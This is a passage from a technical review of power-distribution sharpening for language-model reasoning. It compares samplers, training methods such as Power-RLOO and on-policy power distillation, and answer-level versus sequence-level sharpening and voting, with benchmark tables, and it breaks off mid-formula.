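The table gives single-sample accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The GRPO model trained on mathematics problems with known answers.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, temperature 1 | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1× |
| Base model, temperature 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 1× |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 18× |
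| Rollouts | 75.8 | 60.4 | 40.9 | 2.5–3.5× |
| Weighted particles | 76.1 | 64.0 | – | 1.5× |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 1×, after training |

The GPQA score for weighted particles is missing because Azizi and colleagues used a stricter rule for reading multiple-choice answers. Under that rule, their method scored 33.3% and Metropolis–Hastings 33.8%. Their method uses a lot of computation, but its running time is short because a graphics processor handles the 64 texts together.

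All three samplers come within four points of GRPO on MATH500 without using any known answers, and they beat it on HumanEval. But lowering the temperature alone produces 77% of the gain that Karan and Du report on MATH500, or 63% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

Some of the leads over GRPO are less impressive than they look. On HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, Karan and Du's method scores 73.2% and the GRPO-trained model scores 13.4%. But the untrained model scores 21.3%, so the GRPO model is a weak baseline. With Qwen2.5-7B, Azizi and colleagues report 78.1% on HumanEval for their method and 56.1% for GRPO. They report 64.0% for the untrained model, whereas Karan and Du report 32.9% for it and the same 56.1% for GRPO. The lead therefore probably reflects a difference in evaluation as well as in method.

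Ji and colleagues found similar gains on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, whose accuracy on MATH500 rose from 57.7% to 74.8%, compared with 68.2% for low-temperature sampling. The gain was small on DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which had already been trained with GRPO and rose only from 49.2% to 50.2%.

The samplers also do well on pass@k. Azizi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 and found that their method and Metropolis–Hastings both reached about 98% at $k = 16$, while GRPO leveled off near 90%. The pass@k curve for Karan and Du's sampler stays above the base model's until the two meet at high $k$. Ji and colleagues made eight attempts at each of 100 problems and found that 62.5% of their sampler's answers were duplicates, compared with 58.3% for low-temperature sampling and 83.3% for GRPO.

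This is good for users, but it is odd for a power distribution with an exponent of 4, which should be much less varied than the base model. Azizi and colleagues take the two samplers' nearly identical pass@k curves as confirmation that both target the same distribution, but two samplers can have the same accuracy without either being close to its target.

### Do the samplers reach their target?

Talwar and colleagues argue that none of the three samplers converges to the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. In their view, all three mostly keep likely text and discard the rest, whatever the exponent.

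They ran Metropolis–Hastings for 400 steps and compared it with a greedy search that ignores the proposal probabilities $q$. As $\alpha$ rose, the sampler increasingly accepted only more likely text and got stuck. They attribute this to $q$ having little influence at high exponents. That explanation doesn't fit Karan and Du's version, in which $q$ cancels most of the probability ratio, but their version can still get stuck because differences in $\log Z_t$ add up over hundreds of tokens. A chain that rarely moves has not necessarily failed, because a correct sampler would also rarely move if a few outputs had most of the probability.

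Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, give a clearer reason to expect slow convergence. A reasoning trace contains only a few important choices, such as which method of proof to use. If that choice comes at token 20 of 600, a random cut lands early enough to change it only about 3% of the time. They instead cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises, and correct the acceptance rule to keep the target distribution the same. They prove that, in a simplified model of reasoning, the number of steps needed to converge then depends on the number of decisions, not the number of tokens.

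In the rollout method, one continuation dominates each average, because the log-probabilities of long continuations can differ by hundreds and raising the probabilities to the power $\alpha - 1$ widens the differences. According to Talwar and colleagues, the method in effect picks the block with the single most likely continuation.

Their evidence is most direct for weighted particles. With $\alpha = 4$ and 64 particles, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, and by the end all the particles descended from six distinct beginnings. Azizi and colleagues themselves report a similar loss of diversity, with an average of about 14 distinct ancestors left after each round of copying. The collapse isn't always so severe. *Sharpen Without Search* reports an effective sample size of about 27 for 64 particles on Qwen3-8B-Base.

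Talwar and colleagues also compared samples at exponents $\alpha$ of 1.5, 2 and 4 on one MATH500 problem. The log-probabilities of the particle sampler's outputs stayed in the same narrow band at all three exponents. The average log-probability would rise with $\alpha$ under the true power distribution. A model trained toward that distribution showed this rise on the same problem, so there was more likely text that the particle sampler missed.

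The collapse also explains the conflicting results on pass@k. Talwar and colleagues found poor pass@k for weighted particles, but they drew all the samples from a single population of near-copies. Azizi and colleagues ran the sampler separately for each sample, which restores variety but takes many times the compute.

### Simple selection as a control

If the samplers work by finding likely text, a cruder search for likely text should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues tested three versions of Best-of-N, all sampling at a temperature of 0.25. The first returns the sample with the highest total log-probability, and the second returns the sample with the highest average log-probability per token. The third generates 16 texts in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and replaces the rest with copies of them. This third version resembles the particle sampler without its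 random, weighted choices.

They also trained models toward the target with a method called Power-RLOO. The table gives their single-sample accuracies in percent, with $\alpha = 4$.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Base: MATH500 | GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: MATH500 | GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini: MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 39.0 | 28.6 | 73.1 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1 | 31.4 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 | 29.4 |
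| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 | 76.9 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 28.0 |
| Best-of-N, average | 67.2 | 32.2 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
| Best-of-N, total | 62.6 | 32.2 | 75.9 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.6 |
| Best-of-N with copying | 70.0 | 29.7 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 45.6 | 26.5 |
| Power-RLOO | collapsed | collapsed | 78.4 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 29.2 |

On MATH500, Best-of-N with copying scores within one point of Power-SMC for every model, which strongly supports the argument. On GPQA, it does worse than plain low-temperature sampling, but GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so chance differences of about three points are normal.

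Azizi and colleagues also tried Best-of-N, which scored 4.5 to 4.7 points below their sampler on MATH500. They chose among finished texts by total log-probability, the version of Best-of-N that gained least in Talwar and colleagues' experiments. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu report that their improved Metropolis–Hastings sampler beats Best-of-N in most settings when both generate about the same number of tokens. These samplers may therefore search more efficiently than Best-of-N, even if they never reach the power distribution.

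### Training a model toward the target

Power-RLOO avoids the sampling problem by changing the model. It is a version of RLHF-Sharpening that uses the base model's log-probability as the reward, so its ideal result is the power distribution.

The model in training, $p_\theta$, starts as the base model at temperature $1/\alpha$, so it only has to learn the look-ahead factor $\zeta$. Training adjusts a small set of added weights and keeps the original weights frozen. The update for each token depends on how the log-probabilities of everything that follows it compare with the average for other responses to the same question. At the start of training, this favors tokens that lead to more certain continuations. Training moves through exponents of 1.5, 2, 3 and 4, with 200 updates at each and 320 responses per update.

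The trained model has explicit probabilities, so the researchers can track the objective as it improves. They can't compute the remaining distance to the target this way, because it depends on the unknown constant $Z_\alpha$.

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Power-RLOO scored highest on both benchmarks, with 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. On Phi-3.5-mini, it scored three points below Power-SMC on MATH500. Talwar and colleagues write that averaged Best-of-N also beat Power-RLOO on GPQA, but in their own scores Power-RLOO did better with both models. They conclude that aiming at the power distribution helps only when the base model already suits the task. This is plausible but not established, since they had only two usable models.

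Mild sharpening ($\alpha = 1.5$) raised pass@k at large $k$ for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500, apparently by making some rare correct solutions likely enough to appear among the $k$ samples. Pass@k fell as the exponent $\alpha$ rose further.

### Length collapse

On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Power-RLOO produced uselessly short responses, but not because it failed to learn the target. A rough calculation shows why the target itself can favor such responses. Tomihari and Sato measured a log-probability of −0.06 per token for low-temperature text from a related model. At that rate, a 600-token solution has a log-probability of −36. If the base model stops almost immediately once in a million times, that short reply has a log-probability of about −14. At $\alpha = 4$, the short reply has as much weight as about $10^{38}$ such solutions.

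Models that have learned to hold conversations rarely stop this early, which may be why the instruction-tuned models in the table did not collapse. The samplers don't collapse either, which Talwar and colleagues take as another sign that the samplers fail to converge. The samplers' outputs are slightly longer than the base model's, averaging 667 tokens with rollouts against 640 for the base model in one comparison by Ji and colleagues.

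Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PowerFlow*, ran into the same problem with a different training method, a generative flow network objective with $p(y \mid x)^\alpha$ as the reward. Response length quickly collapsed, and it also collapsed under reinforcement learning toward the same target. Averaging the log-probability over tokens helped at first, but the models then learned to write repetitive text, whose tokens are easy to predict.

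Their solution is to minimize

$$\left(\log Z'(x) + \frac{1}{|y|} \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}\right)^2,$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response and the model learns $Z'(x)$ during training. At the optimum, the output distribution is proportional to $p(y \mid x)^\alpha / Z'(x)^{|y|}$. When $Z'(x)$ is below 1, each extra token earns a bonus that offsets the bias toward short responses. Chen and colleagues report stable lengths and accuracy that matches or exceeds GRPO's. This success doesn't vindicate the exact power distribution, because the bonus changes which outputs are most probable whenever their lengths differ.

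### On-Policy Power Distillation

*Sharpen Without Search* reports much larger gains from training than Talwar and colleagues do. Its method, on-policy power distillation (OPPD), builds the particle sampler into training. The model generates 16 candidate solutions at temperature 0.25, and a frozen copy of the original model is used to weight them. Training then makes each candidate more probable in proportion to its weight. An optional second term keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to those of the frozen copy at low temperature. The main runs used 300 updates, each on two grade-school mathematics questions without their answers.

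The headline result is a 23-point gain on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, comparing the trained and untrained models at temperature 1. The gain falls to 8.4 points when the untrained model's temperature is lowered to 0.25, which requires no training or extra compute. The table gives MATH500 accuracy in percent for the models tested at both temperatures.

| Model | Untrained, temp. 1 | OPPD, temp. 1 | Untrained, temp. 0.25 | OPPD, temp. 0.25 |
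|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.3 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 65.5 | 78.3 | 78.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 65.5 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 85.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 47.1 | 51.5 | 47.1 | 49.9 |

For Qwen3-8B-Base, lowering the temperature helps as much as training and then sampling at temperature 1. At equal low temperatures, three of the four models gain between 2.5 and 3.5 points from training, close to the 3.0 that Talwar and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each gain is uncertain, with a standard error of about 2.9 points, but all three are in the same direction. Most of the disagreement between the two papers therefore comes from the baseline.

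The exception is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where two further training runs gained even more. This model is unusual because it improves under many kinds of training, including training with rewards unrelated to correctness, and the researchers caution that results on other models matter as much. Talwar and colleagues did not test this model.

The two methods also have slightly different targets. In the particle sampler, a text that ends early keeps its weight while the others continue to lose theirs. This could train a model to stop reasoning too soon, so OPPD lowers the weight of finished texts by the average loss of the unfinished ones. In a test of the weighting, this correction removed a preference of about 26 tokens for shorter texts. It also removes a preference that belongs to the power distribution, and may be why OPPD worked on base models while Power-RLOO collapsed on one.

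OPPD also sharpens the model much less than the target exponent specifies. The researchers estimated the exponent reached by comparing the trained model's log-probabilities with the original model's. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a target of 4, the estimate was 2.0 on the model's own outputs.

Starting from the same Qwen3-8B-Base checkpoint, OPPD scored 78.3% on MATH500 and GRPO scored 74.5%, both at temperature 1, where the untrained model is weakest. Each method generated 9,600 responses, a tiny budget for GRPO, which learned nothing from 39% of its question draws because all 16 responses were right or all were wrong. OPPD also added 9.3 points to a GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the researchers call the two methods complementary. But the combined score, 73.3%, is the same as for OPPD alone, and on GSM8K the combination did worse than OPPD alone (79.4% against 86.5%). The combination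 did better only on AIME, a harder competition, where it scored 12.9% against 10.8% for either method alone.

### Three explanations for the gains

Sampling at temperature 1 occasionally picks very improbable tokens, and some of them make the solution go wrong. If one token in a thousand does this, 45% of 600-token solutions contain at least one such token. A temperature of 0.25 makes these tokens extremely rare. This would explain why, in Talwar and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, low temperature alone provides 76% of Power-SMC's gain on MATH500.

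A result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Sharpen Without Search* fits this explanation. The model's default settings already use a temperature of 0.6 and exclude the least probable tokens. Lowering the temperature from that default to 0.25 added only 0.6 points on MATH500. Low temperature also favors the more probable of the good options, so a direct test would exclude improbable tokens at temperature 1 and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

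Searching for likely text explains a good part of what remains. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base on MATH500, Best-of-N with copying scores 6.9 points higher than low-temperature sampling, and Power-SMC scores 7.5 points higher. The search seems to help mostly while the text is unfinished, since choosing among finished texts by total log-probability gave 62.6%, no better than low temperature alone.

The OPPD paper reports a similar result. Sampling with 16 particles raised the accuracy of untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 66.8% to 79.2% on 250 problems. At the end, 78.9% of the particles were correct, so picking one by its weight made almost no difference. The paper concludes that ranking finished answers by model probability should not be expected to help. The test can't establish that in general, because the sampler resets its weights whenever it copies texts, and near-copies often share an answer.

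Searching for likely text is still sharpening in the broad sense, so these results don't refute the idea that likelier outputs are better. They do count against a special role for the power distribution at $\alpha = 4$. In Karan and Du's own tests, accuracy was fairly stable at exponents of 2 and above, although Ji and colleagues found that 8 was worse than 4 or 5.

The best evidence that the target itself matters is that Power-RLOO beat Power-SMC on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 1.5 points on MATH500 and 5.2 on GPQA. However, training may have helped in other ways, for example by making more responses finish within the 1,564-token limit. The improved sampler of Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu is more accurate than the original sampler with the same target, which is also consistent with the target mattering. But cutting at decision points also improves the search, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether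 the target or the search is responsible.

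## Sharpening traces compared with sharpening answers

The power distribution weights each derivation separately, even when two derivations reach the same answer. Majority voting adds together all derivations of an answer before comparing answers, so the two methods can favor different answers to the same question.

### Voting as an estimate of the answer marginal

Suppose a model writes $N$ independent outputs with final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$. The share of the vote that goes to answer $a$ is

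$$\hat m(a) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a].$$

The expected share of votes for answer $a$ is $m(a \mid x)$, so the vote shares are a Monte Carlo (random-sampling) estimate of the answer marginal. In the library example, the correct answer leads by 0.20 on average. The standard deviation of that lead is 0.57 with three votes and 0.10 with 101, so the larger vote is much more reliable.

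*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) checked this by comparing the winner of a vote over a few sampled answers with the most frequent answer in a much larger sample. The match rate approached 100% as more answers were included in each vote. The vote converges on the model's most probable answer, which may be wrong, although the paper calls it "the true answer".

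Wang, Wei and colleagues described voting this way in 2022. They treated the reasoning path as a latent variable and called their procedure "sample-and-marginalize". They also tried weighted votes, and those results are directly relevant to sharpening. The table gives percent accuracy for PaLM-540B with 40 samples per question.

| How each sample counts | GSM8K | MultiArith | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA |
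|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vote, greedy decoding | 56.5 | 94.7 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| By its sequence probability | 59.9 | 92.2 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| By its average probability per token | 74.1 | 99.3 | 86.8 | 80.7 |
| Equally | 74.4 | 99.3 | 86.6 | 80.7 |

The second row roughly corresponds to sequence-level sharpening with $\alpha = 2$. The model samples a trace and answer with probability $p(z, a \mid x)$, so weighting them by that probability again gives each answer an expected total of $\sum_z p(z, a \mid x)^2$. The match is not exact because the samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.7 from the 40 most probable tokens. This weighting lost most of the benefit of voting on GSM8K and did worse than greedy decoding on the other three benchmarks. Averaging over tokens made the weights nearly equal, so the result was almost the same as an ordinary vote.

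### The chance that two samples agree

Two independent samples give the same answer with probability

$$\sum_a m(a \mid x)^2,$$

which is $0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52$ for the library question. If we draw pairs of samples and keep only those that agree, answer $a$ appears with probability $m(a \mid x)^2 / \sum_{a'} m(a' \mid x)^2$. This is exactly answer-level sharpening with $\alpha = 2$. Keeping only unanimous groups of $K$ samples gives answer-level sharpening with $\alpha = K$. For the library question, 16% of groups of four are unanimous, and 84% of those agree on the correct answer.

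Answer-level sharpening never lowers the agreement between final answers. For the library question, agreement rises from 52% to 57% at $\alpha = 2$ and to 72% at $\alpha = 4$, whereas sequence-level sharpening with the same exponents lowers it slightly. Agreement alone does not measure correctness, because it would be the same if the probabilities of the right and wrong answers were swapped.

### The penalty for many routes

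Let $S_\alpha(a)$ be the total weight of answer $a$ under sequence-level sharpening, before normalization. Since $p(z, a \mid x) = m(a \mid x)\, p(z \mid x, a)$,

$$S_\alpha(a) = \sum_z p(z, a \mid x)^\alpha = m(a \mid x)^\alpha \sum_z p(z \mid x, a)^\alpha.$$

The last sum measures how concentrated the posterior over traces is. The Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$ is a standard way to express this:

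$$H_\alpha(a) = \frac{1}{1 - \alpha} \log \sum_z p(z \mid x, a)^\alpha.$$

Solving for the sum and substituting gives

$$S_\alpha(a) = m(a \mid x)^\alpha\, e^{-(\alpha - 1) H_\alpha(a)}.$$

The first factor is the answer's weight under answer-level sharpening. The second penalizes an answer for being reached in many ways. The quantity $e^{H_\alpha(a)}$ acts as an effective number of traces, equal to $n$ when $n$ traces are equally likely. At $\alpha = 4$, an answer with three equally likely traces therefore has 1/27 of the weight it would have if a single trace had the same total probability.

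In the library example at $\alpha = 2$, the effective number of traces is 2.35 for the correct answer (19) and 1.36 for the wrong answer (5). Dividing $0.60^2$ and $0.40^2$ by these numbers gives weights of 0.153 and 0.117, so the correct answer's share is 57%. Answer-level sharpening omits the division, which makes the correct answer's share 69%.

The penalty can be very large for real traces, because each rewording counts as a separate trace. Suppose one answer has a marginal probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1. If the traces for the first answer contain five more choices between two equally likely wordings, they are 32 times as numerous. At $\alpha = 4$, the higher marginal favors the first answer by a factor of $9^4 = 6{,}561$, but the penalty favors the second by a factor of $32^3 = 32{,}768$, so the second answer becomes more probable. The approximate samplers may not show the full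 effect, since they probably stop well short of the power distribution.

Sequence-level sharpening penalizes a mistake that a model makes in many different ways, so the penalty doesn't always fall on the right answer.

### Two opposite cases

*Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the first kind. Three traces with probability 0.2 each lead to one answer, and a single trace with probability 0.4 leads to another. Suppose the three traces are correct. At $\alpha = 4$, sharpening the traces gives the correct answer a total weight of $3 \times 0.2^4 = 0.0048$ and the wrong answer a weight of $0.4^4 = 0.0256$, so the correct answer's share falls from 0.60 to 0.16. Answer-level sharpening uses each answer's total probability instead, so the weights are $0.6^4$ and $0.4^4$, and the correct answer's share rises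 to 0.84.

In the opposite case, sequence-level sharpening favors the correct answer and answer-level sharpening favors a wrong one. In the earlier example, one correct output has probability 0.3 and seven incorrect outputs have probability 0.1 each, and sequence-level sharpening at $\alpha = 4$ raises the correct share to 0.92. If all seven incorrect outputs lead to the same wrong answer, that answer has a total probability of 0.7. Answer-level sharpening then gives the correct and wrong answers weights of $0.3^4$ and $0.7^4$, so the correct share falls to 0.03.

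| Share of the correct answer | Base model | Sequence-level, $\alpha = 2$ | Sequence-level, $\alpha = 4$ | Answer-level, $\alpha = 2$ | Answer-level, $\alpha = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct traces, one wrong | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| One correct trace, seven to one wrong answer | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| One correct trace, seven to different wrong answers | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

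In the last row, every answer has a single trace, so the penalty disappears and the two kinds of sharpening are the same. Which kind works better on real questions depends on whether correct answers or common mistakes have more varied traces, which can't be calculated in advance.

### Marginal sharpening

Arzhantsev and colleagues argue that the first case is typical for reasoning, because many derivations lead to the same correct result. They also point out that voting works for short answers that can be matched automatically, but correct programs or proofs are rarely identical, so exact-text voting divides the votes among them. Their method, marginal sharpening, targets the distribution proportional to $m(a \mid x)^\alpha$ without counting matching answers.

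When $\alpha$ is a whole number $K$, this target has a convenient form. Multiplying out the sum over traces $K$ times gives

$$m(a \mid x)^K = \Big(\sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, z)\Big)^K = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, \dots, z_K}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{K} p(a \mid x, z_i)\right],$$

where the $K$ traces are independent samples from the model. If each trace determines its answer, the product is 1 when all $K$ traces lead to $a$ and 0 otherwise, so its average is the chance of a unanimous group.

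The decoder first samples $S$ groups of $K$ traces. It then writes one answer, token by token, with all the traces in view. The probability of the next token $v$ is

$$q(v \mid x, a_{<t}) \propto \sum_{s=1}^{S} w_s \prod_{i=1}^{K} p\big(v \mid x, z_i^{(s)}, a_{<t}\big),$$

where $w_s$ is proportional to the probability that the traces in group $s$ jointly gave to the answer so far. A token scores well if every trace in some group makes it likely.

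This is an approximation for two reasons. First, the decoder omits a factor that multiplies each term in the exact formula and measures how well the traces in the group agree on everything that could follow $v$. Computing this factor requires a sum over all possible endings, much like the look-ahead factor $\zeta$ in the power distribution. Second, the decoder averages over a handful of groups instead of all possible groups.

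The library question isolates the second effect because its answer is a single step. With $K = 4$, the exact target gives the correct answer 84% of the time. A decoder with one group of four traces gives it 73% of the time, since the group can contain mostly faulty traces. A vote among four sampled answers, with ties broken at random, is right 65% of the time. The decoder does better than the vote here because it uses each trace's answer probabilities instead of a single draw from them.

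Arzhantsev and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3 models with 32 traces per question and a limit of 8,192 tokens. The table gives percent accuracy, with $K = 4$ and $S = 8$ for marginal sharpening. HumanEval+ contains the HumanEval problems with stricter tests, and LiveCodeBench contains contest programming problems.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-8B: MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
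|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 70.9 | 84.3 | 26.6 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Power sampling, $\alpha = 4$ | 69.4 or 64.8 | 89.0 | 30.3 | – | – | – |
| Vote among 32 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 27.4 | 93.2 | 85.4 | 30.9 |
| Marginal sharpening | 84.2 | 91.5 | 30.9 | 92.8 | 86.0 | 34.9 |

The paper reports two different scores for power sampling with Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, one in its main results and one in its appendix. Both are lower than the score for ordinary sampling. It reports no power sampling score for Qwen3-8B because each prompt took more than four hours.

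Voting was the best method on MATH-500 for all three models tested, including Qwen3-1.7B, though marginal sharpening was close behind. Marginal sharpening came first on the programming benchmarks, but voting was at a disadvantage there because it compared programs as text. Grouping programs by what they do would make voting a stronger baseline. Marginal sharpening's lead over power sampling on HumanEval+ was four problems out of 164, and power sampling scored slightly higher on LiveCodeBench with limits of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The difference in speed is much clearer. At 8,192 tokens, a HumanEval+ problem took about 3 minutes with marginal sharpening and 115 with power sampling.

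A method that draws 32 traces has 32 chances to finish one within the token limit, which probably explains some of its gain over single samples. At temperature 1, Qwen3-4B scored 29.2% on MATH-500 with a limit of 2,048 tokens, 45.1% with 4,096 and 70.9% with 8,192. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 80.6% with 8,192. The 4B model was apparently running out of tokens on many problems.

The exact exponent seems to matter little. With 32 traces in total, scores for $K = 32$ and $S = 1$ were mostly close to those for $K = 4$ and $S = 8$. Arzhantsev and colleagues suggest that stronger sharpening and a better approximation offset each other. They also tried a more compute-intensive correction for the factor that the decoder omits. On the 62 LiveCodeBench problems where the decoder produced usable code both with and without the correction, 41 pairs of programs were identical, and the other 21 differed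 only in details such as variable names or equivalent rewrites. These checks suggest that the benefit comes from combining traces, regardless of the exact target.

### Separate exponents for traces and answers

Wang, Deng and colleagues combine the two kinds of sharpening. Their method, decoupled marginal sharpening, first raises the probability of each trace to an exponent $\alpha_Z$, then computes the answer marginal from the sharpened traces and raises it to a second exponent $\alpha_A$:

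$$m_{\alpha_Z}(a \mid x) \propto \sum_z p(z \mid x)^{\alpha_Z}\, p(a \mid x, z), \qquad q(a \mid x) \propto m_{\alpha_Z}(a \mid x)^{\alpha_A}.$$

Setting $\alpha_Z = 1$ recovers marginal sharpening. In practice, the method generates 16 weighted traces with a particle sampler, draws 32 candidate answers, and scores each complete answer under all 16 traces. The table gives percent accuracy for Qwen3-8B.

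| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | HumanEval | AIME 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 71.7 | 50.7 | 83.7 | 55.6 |
| Power-SMC | 75.5 | 50.3 | 86.0 | 47.2 |
| Marginal sharpening | 74.3 | 58.6 | 87.0 | 71.7 |
| Separate exponents | 85.5 | 59.9 | 95.9 | 77.2 |

Power-SMC beat marginal sharpening on MATH500 but lost to it on the other three benchmarks. The two other models tested showed the same pattern. The MATH500 result conflicts with that of Arzhantsev and colleagues, although the power samplers and token limits differed. The baselines did not include majority voting, which is a serious omission on mathematics, where voting had been the strongest baseline.

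On AIME, sharpening the traces was unnecessary. Wang, Deng and colleagues measured the average chance of returning a correct answer with each part switched on or off:

- With no sharpening of either kind, it was 66.5%.
- With $\alpha_A = 4$ alone, it rose to 76.9%.
- Adding $\alpha_Z = 1.005$ lowered it to 74.6%, and to 76.8% in a version that keeps the traces more varied.

The unsharpened version scored about 11 points higher than ordinary sampling. It ends any trace that reaches the limit and forces an answer, which ordinary sampling and Power-SMC don't do in these experiments. About half of the improvement from 55.6% to 76.9% therefore seems to come from always getting an answer, and the rest from sharpening the answers.

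If the log-probabilities of two long traces differ by 400, an exponent of 1.005 multiplies the relative weight of the likelier one by $e^2$, or about 7. Even this slight sharpening reduced the share of AIME problems with a correct answer among the 32 candidates from 82.8% to 78.3%.

Results on HumanEval were similar. For Qwen3-4B, the researchers replaced the particle sampler with a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which uses much more compute, and tried trace exponents from 1 to 4 while holding $\alpha_A$ at 4. Accuracy stayed between 95.1% and 96.6%. The gain of more than ten points over marginal sharpening on MATH500 is harder to explain, because the researchers ran no similar test on that benchmark.

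### When power sampling makes a vote worse

Voting on the results of power sampling does not remove the penalty, because the vote converges on the answer with the largest $S_\alpha(a)$, which includes the penalty. In the first of the two cases above, more votes would only make the wrong answer more certain to win.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, tested this combination on three models and three benchmarks. They drew eight ordinary samples per question and compared an equal vote with one weighted by $p(y \mid x)^3$. Given enough samples, this weighting reproduces a vote under the power distribution with $\alpha = 4$. They voted on final answers for LiveAoPSBench (olympiad mathematics) and PHYSICS (university physics). For BigCodeBench (programming), they used ModeX, which picks a representative response based on similarity. "Repaired" is their own weighting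 scheme. Scores are in percent.

| Benchmark and model | Single sample | Equal weights | Power weights | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, Nemotron-4B | 17.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| BigCodeBench, Ministral-8B | 29.1 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| LiveAoPSBench, Nemotron-4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 | 33.1 |
| LiveAoPSBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
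| LiveAoPSBench, Ministral-8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 51.6 |
| PHYSICS, Nemotron-4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 | 23.6 |
| PHYSICS, Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| PHYSICS, Ministral-8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 |

Power weights lowered the score in seven of the nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. The researchers trace the problem to two mismatches.

Coverage mismatch means that sharpening concentrates probability on a few traces, while a vote depends on the combined support for each answer. The total probability of correct traces can rise even as the vote gets worse. Suppose two correct traces have probability 0.20 each, one wrong trace has 0.30, and 30 other traces with 0.01 each lead to different wrong answers. At $\alpha = 2$, the correct share rises from 0.40 to 0.46 because the 30 unlikely traces lose most of their probability. But the strongest wrong answer rises from 0.30 to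 0.52 and now wins the vote.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in a representative setting. Power weights raised the average probability of a correct trace from 0.433 to 0.464, but lowered the correct answer's average lead over the strongest wrong answer from 0.132 to −0.072. Pass@k would not reveal this problem, since it depends only on the total probability of correct outputs.

Dose mismatch means that the same exponent changes some questions far more than others. At $\alpha = 4$, if two traces differ by 0.5 in log-probability, the likelier one gains a factor of 4.5 relative to the other. If they differ by 10, it gains a factor of about $10^{13}$. For exponents close to 1, the total change in the distribution is approximately

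$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\alpha \,\|\, p) \approx \frac{(\alpha - 1)^2}{2}\, \mathrm{Var}\left[\log p(y \mid x)\right],$$

so a question whose outputs vary ten times as much in log-probability, measured by the standard deviation, undergoes about 100 times as much change. This fits the finding of Xiao and colleagues that the best exponent differs between questions.

The size of the losses needs some caution, because Yang and colleagues reweighted ordinary samples instead of drawing new ones from a power sampler. With only eight samples and weights of $p^3$, the most probable output usually has nearly all the weight, so the weighted vote amounts to returning that output. The scores fit this reading, since power weights beat a single sample in seven of the nine settings but usually lost to an equally weighted vote.

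In *Score × Decoder*, Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026) show the difference between reweighting and sampling, using Qwen3-1.7B on MATH500. When they weighted the votes of 100 samples by $p^4$, the base model's accuracy fell toward that of picking the single most probable sample. When they used the same score to guide a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, single-sample accuracy rose from 48.8% to 54.0%. They explain that one extreme score can decide a weighted vote, whereas each sampler chain compares only one candidate with the next.

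Yang and colleagues did run a check with a real power sampler. On 1,118 multi-step reasoning questions, they compared a vote over eight runs of Power-SMC with a weighted vote over the particles from a single run. The two methods gave the same answer 99.55% of the time. However, both used particles from Power-SMC, so the check doesn't test whether reweighting eight ordinary samples is an adequate substitute.

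### A gentler weighting

The repair, Relative-Rank SoftSat, replaces log-probability with rank. If $u$ is the fraction of the samples for a question that are no more probable than a given one, that sample's weight is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\beta\left[1 - \big(1 - \min\{u/m,\, 1\}\big)^2\right]\right),$$

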